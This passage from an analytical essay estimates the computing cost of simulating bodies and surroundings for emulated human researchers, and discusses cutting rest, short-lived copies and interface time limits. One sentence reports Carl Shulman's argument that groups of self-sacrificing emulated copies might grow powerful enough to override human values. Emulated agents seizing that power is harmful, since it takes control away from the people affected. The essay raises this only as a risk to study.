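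The computing power needed for the brain is far more uncertain, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. If the brain takes B FLOPS and the body and surroundings take W, then the body and surroundings account for W/(B + W) of the total. The table uses Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for B and 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS for W.

| What the brain model includes | Brain, in FLOPS | Share for body and surroundings |
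|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 33% |
| Every neuron's spikes | 10¹⁸ | 0.05% |
| Electrical activity in each part of every neuron | 10²² | 0.000005% |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | Practically zero |

The figure of 10¹⁸ seems to be a mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per update and a thousand updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹. Using the corrected figure would make the body's share ten times smaller.

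Even if emulating a brain takes only 10¹⁸ FLOPS, a project would have to remove the simulated bodies and surroundings of 2,000 emulated researchers to free enough computing power to run one more. If sight turned out to need 10,000 TFLOPS, the body and surroundings would still account for only about 1% of the computing power each researcher uses.

Existing simulations also suggest that leaving out the body would save little computing. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion simplified neurons that ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, at least 65 times slower than a living brain. Adding one more processor to simulate a body would have barely increased the total computing used.

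Simulating a body might require even less extra hardware, because memory may limit a brain emulation before arithmetic does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak speed of processors has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which they can read memory has grown only 1.6-fold. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of every neuron's spikes would need 8,000 terabytes of memory. That would fill 100,000 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, a common size. Together they could perform about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, several times what the model needs, so the body and surroundings could run on the spare capacity.

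### When the body becomes expensive

In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOPS would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. If emulating a brain took only this much computing, simulating the body and surroundings would take a third of the total. Leaving them out would let a project run 50% more researchers on the same machines.

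Carlsmith, however, was estimating the computing needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, not to emulate a brain. A program could prove theorems as well as a particular mathematician without her memories, character or body. To get her judgement, a project would have to reproduce how her brain works, which probably takes more computing.

Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program can save work by updating a connection only when a signal reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the computing needed by roughly a hundredfold, though less in a densely connected network with a lot of activity. If it cut the computing for the brain from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁶ FLOPS, the simulated body and surroundings would account for about 5% of the total.

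Running a person faster doesn't change the shares of computing that go to the brain, body and surroundings. At a hundred times normal speed, the computers have to simulate a hundred seconds of all three every second. Timing does become harder, because if touch needs a thousand updates per second of the person's own time, the simulators get only ten microseconds for each one. Light travels three kilometres in that time and signals in cables are slower, so the body simulator would have to be physically close to the brain emulator.

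Emulated people need company anyway, and sharing a world reduces the computing needed per person. If ten people work in the same virtual office, the environment simulator has to calculate the furniture, the weather and the light on the walls only once, though each person still needs a body and their own view. Suppose 300 of the 500 TFLOPS are for one person's body and senses and 200 are for things everyone shares. Ten colleagues would then need 300 + 200/10 = 320 TFLOPS each. That split is invented, but any group whose members run at the same speed would save computing by sharing an environment.

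### Larger savings from cutting the brain or rest

To save a lot of computing, a project would have to leave out parts of the brain or reduce the time an emulated person spends not working.

Omitting the cerebellum may save little computing, even though it contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Connections usually account for most of the computing, and the cerebellum may have relatively few of them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model that gives it 5.4 trillion synapses, while the neocortex has an estimated 164 trillion. On those numbers, leaving out the cerebellum would remove only about 3% of the synapses in the two combined. The saving could be larger in a program that updates synapses only when signals arrive, because updating the neurons would then take up a larger share of the computing.

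Leaving out the cerebellum could also impair a researcher's thinking, as damage to it does in living adults. Even a researcher who works only with text would need her visual areas, which cover perhaps a quarter of the human cortex, because people use them to read and to picture things. Without them, engineers would have to feed words directly into her language areas, which nobody knows how to do. The result would be an emulation of someone with a severe brain injury, and her colleagues' trust in the original person would no longer be a good reason to trust the emulation.

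Cutting rest saves more computing than cutting senses, and it leaves the brain intact. A sleeping brain stays active, so emulating an hour of sleep takes about as much computing as emulating an hour of work. A researcher who works h hours out of every 24 therefore needs 24/h times as much computing per working hour as one who never stops. That is three times as much for an eight-hour day and 4.2 times as much for a 40-hour week. Running the nights at high speed would shorten the wait but require just as many operations.

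Going from an eight-hour day to continuous work would cut the cost of each working hour by two-thirds, so a project under pressure to save money has far more reason to take away an emulated person's time off than her sense of touch.

### Proposals for lean emulated workers

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), about an economy run by emulated people, describes a way for employers to avoid paying for rest. An employer saves the state of a rested, motivated worker and starts a copy, which Hanson calls a "spur", to do a task that takes a few hours. The spur then ends or retires, and a new copy from the same saved state does the next task. Hanson doesn't expect employers to save much money on surroundings, because he thinks pleasant virtual ones would cost little compared with running a brain.

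In a 2010 paper, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. Such a group could keep replacing tired or distracted members with fresh ones. Shulman thought these groups could help solve coordination problems but might also become powerful enough to override human values.

Writers on AI-safety forums have discussed running emulated copies of trusted researchers at high speed during the period when AI is becoming dangerous. A stripped-down interface would suit this plan, since a copy that exists for only one afternoon has little need for detailed simulated surroundings.

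The most serious objection is that ending a copy looks very much like killing a person. Retiring copies to a much slower speed instead would avoid this. At a thousandth of normal speed, running someone for a calendar year takes as much computing as about nine hours at full speed. But the retired copies would accumulate. A project that started three copies a day would have almost 1,100 after a year, and together they would use more computing than one researcher at full speed.

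Short-lived copies also lose whatever they learn unless they write it down. Each copy has to spend time reading about the task, so if a session lasts L hours and reading takes b of them, each productive hour requires L/(L − b) hours of running time. With four-hour sessions and an hour of reading, that is 1.33 hours, much less than the three hours required with an ordinary working day. Short sessions might work well for checking a proof but would suit theoretical research badly, because a theorist may carry a half-formed idea for months before she can explain it.

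A hundred copies of one mathematician also have the same blind spots, so if one misses an error in a proof, the others probably will too.

An emulated researcher may also be harder to trust than the original. Her colleagues know how the original behaves when she sleeps at night and sees her family, but they have never seen how the emulation behaves when she knows she will be deleted at five o'clock. Removing most of her senses might also make her easier to persuade, as happened to volunteers in sensory deprivation experiments.

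Even an emulated worker with no simulated body or rest might be too expensive to be useful. If she needed 100,000 graphics processors and each cost $2 an hour to rent, she would cost $200,000 an hour. If she had only 164 trillion synapses to store, she would need about 16,000 processors, which would still cost $32,000 an hour. At those prices, hiring the living mathematician would make more sense than running an emulated one without a body.

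### How long someone could use each interface

Nobody has tested any of these interfaces on an emulated person, so every time limit in the table is a guess, though some guesses have more evidence behind them than others. The limits are in the person's own time and assume that operators stop earlier if she asks or shows signs of distress.

| Interface | What it includes | Longest session | Basis for the guess |
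|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Words in and out, with no signals from a body | None | No living person has lost every bodily signal, so no evidence supports even a short session |
| Text with a quiet body | A page to read, a way to reply, breathing, heartbeat and balance | 1 hour | Most people find an hour in a flotation tank relaxing, but they keep their whole body |
| Desk | Sight, sound, working hands, position sense, balance, a heart that reacts, and a view of a room | 8 hours | Office workers have spent full days in headsets, with some discomfort, and went home afterwards |
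| Generic body in a few rooms | All the main senses, walking, sleep and some company | 1 week | One enthusiast spent a week in a headset; four of the six Mars-500 crew showed distress or disturbed behaviour over 520 days |
| Body like the original in varied surroundings | Everything above, plus outdoor places, friends and free time | No fixed limit, but extend in steps | Ordinary life is the closest comparison |

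The guess for text with a quiet body may be too cautious, because someone reading and writing has much more to do than someone floating in the dark. The guess for the desk may be too optimistic, because the office workers in headsets could still feel their own legs, stomachs and chairs. A desk interface should therefore include at least simple versions of those sensations.

A text-only interface would leave out some of the signals that take the least computing to simulate. A simple model of body chemistry needs only about 2.5 million FLOPS, and McGuigan's estimate for sight is about 200 million times higher. Leaving out hormones, heartbeat and balance would therefore save almost no computing, and it might do a great deal of harm.

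If computing power is short, it is better to simplify the graphics than to remove a sense. A single graphics card could draw a decent virtual office, and even if emulating the researcher's brain took only 10¹⁵ FLOPS, the card would add just 8% to the computing needed.

Frequently switching a researcher between bodies could itself make her feel detached. It would be safer to keep her in one body and save computing on the parts she can't perceive, such as the soft tissue inside her legs.
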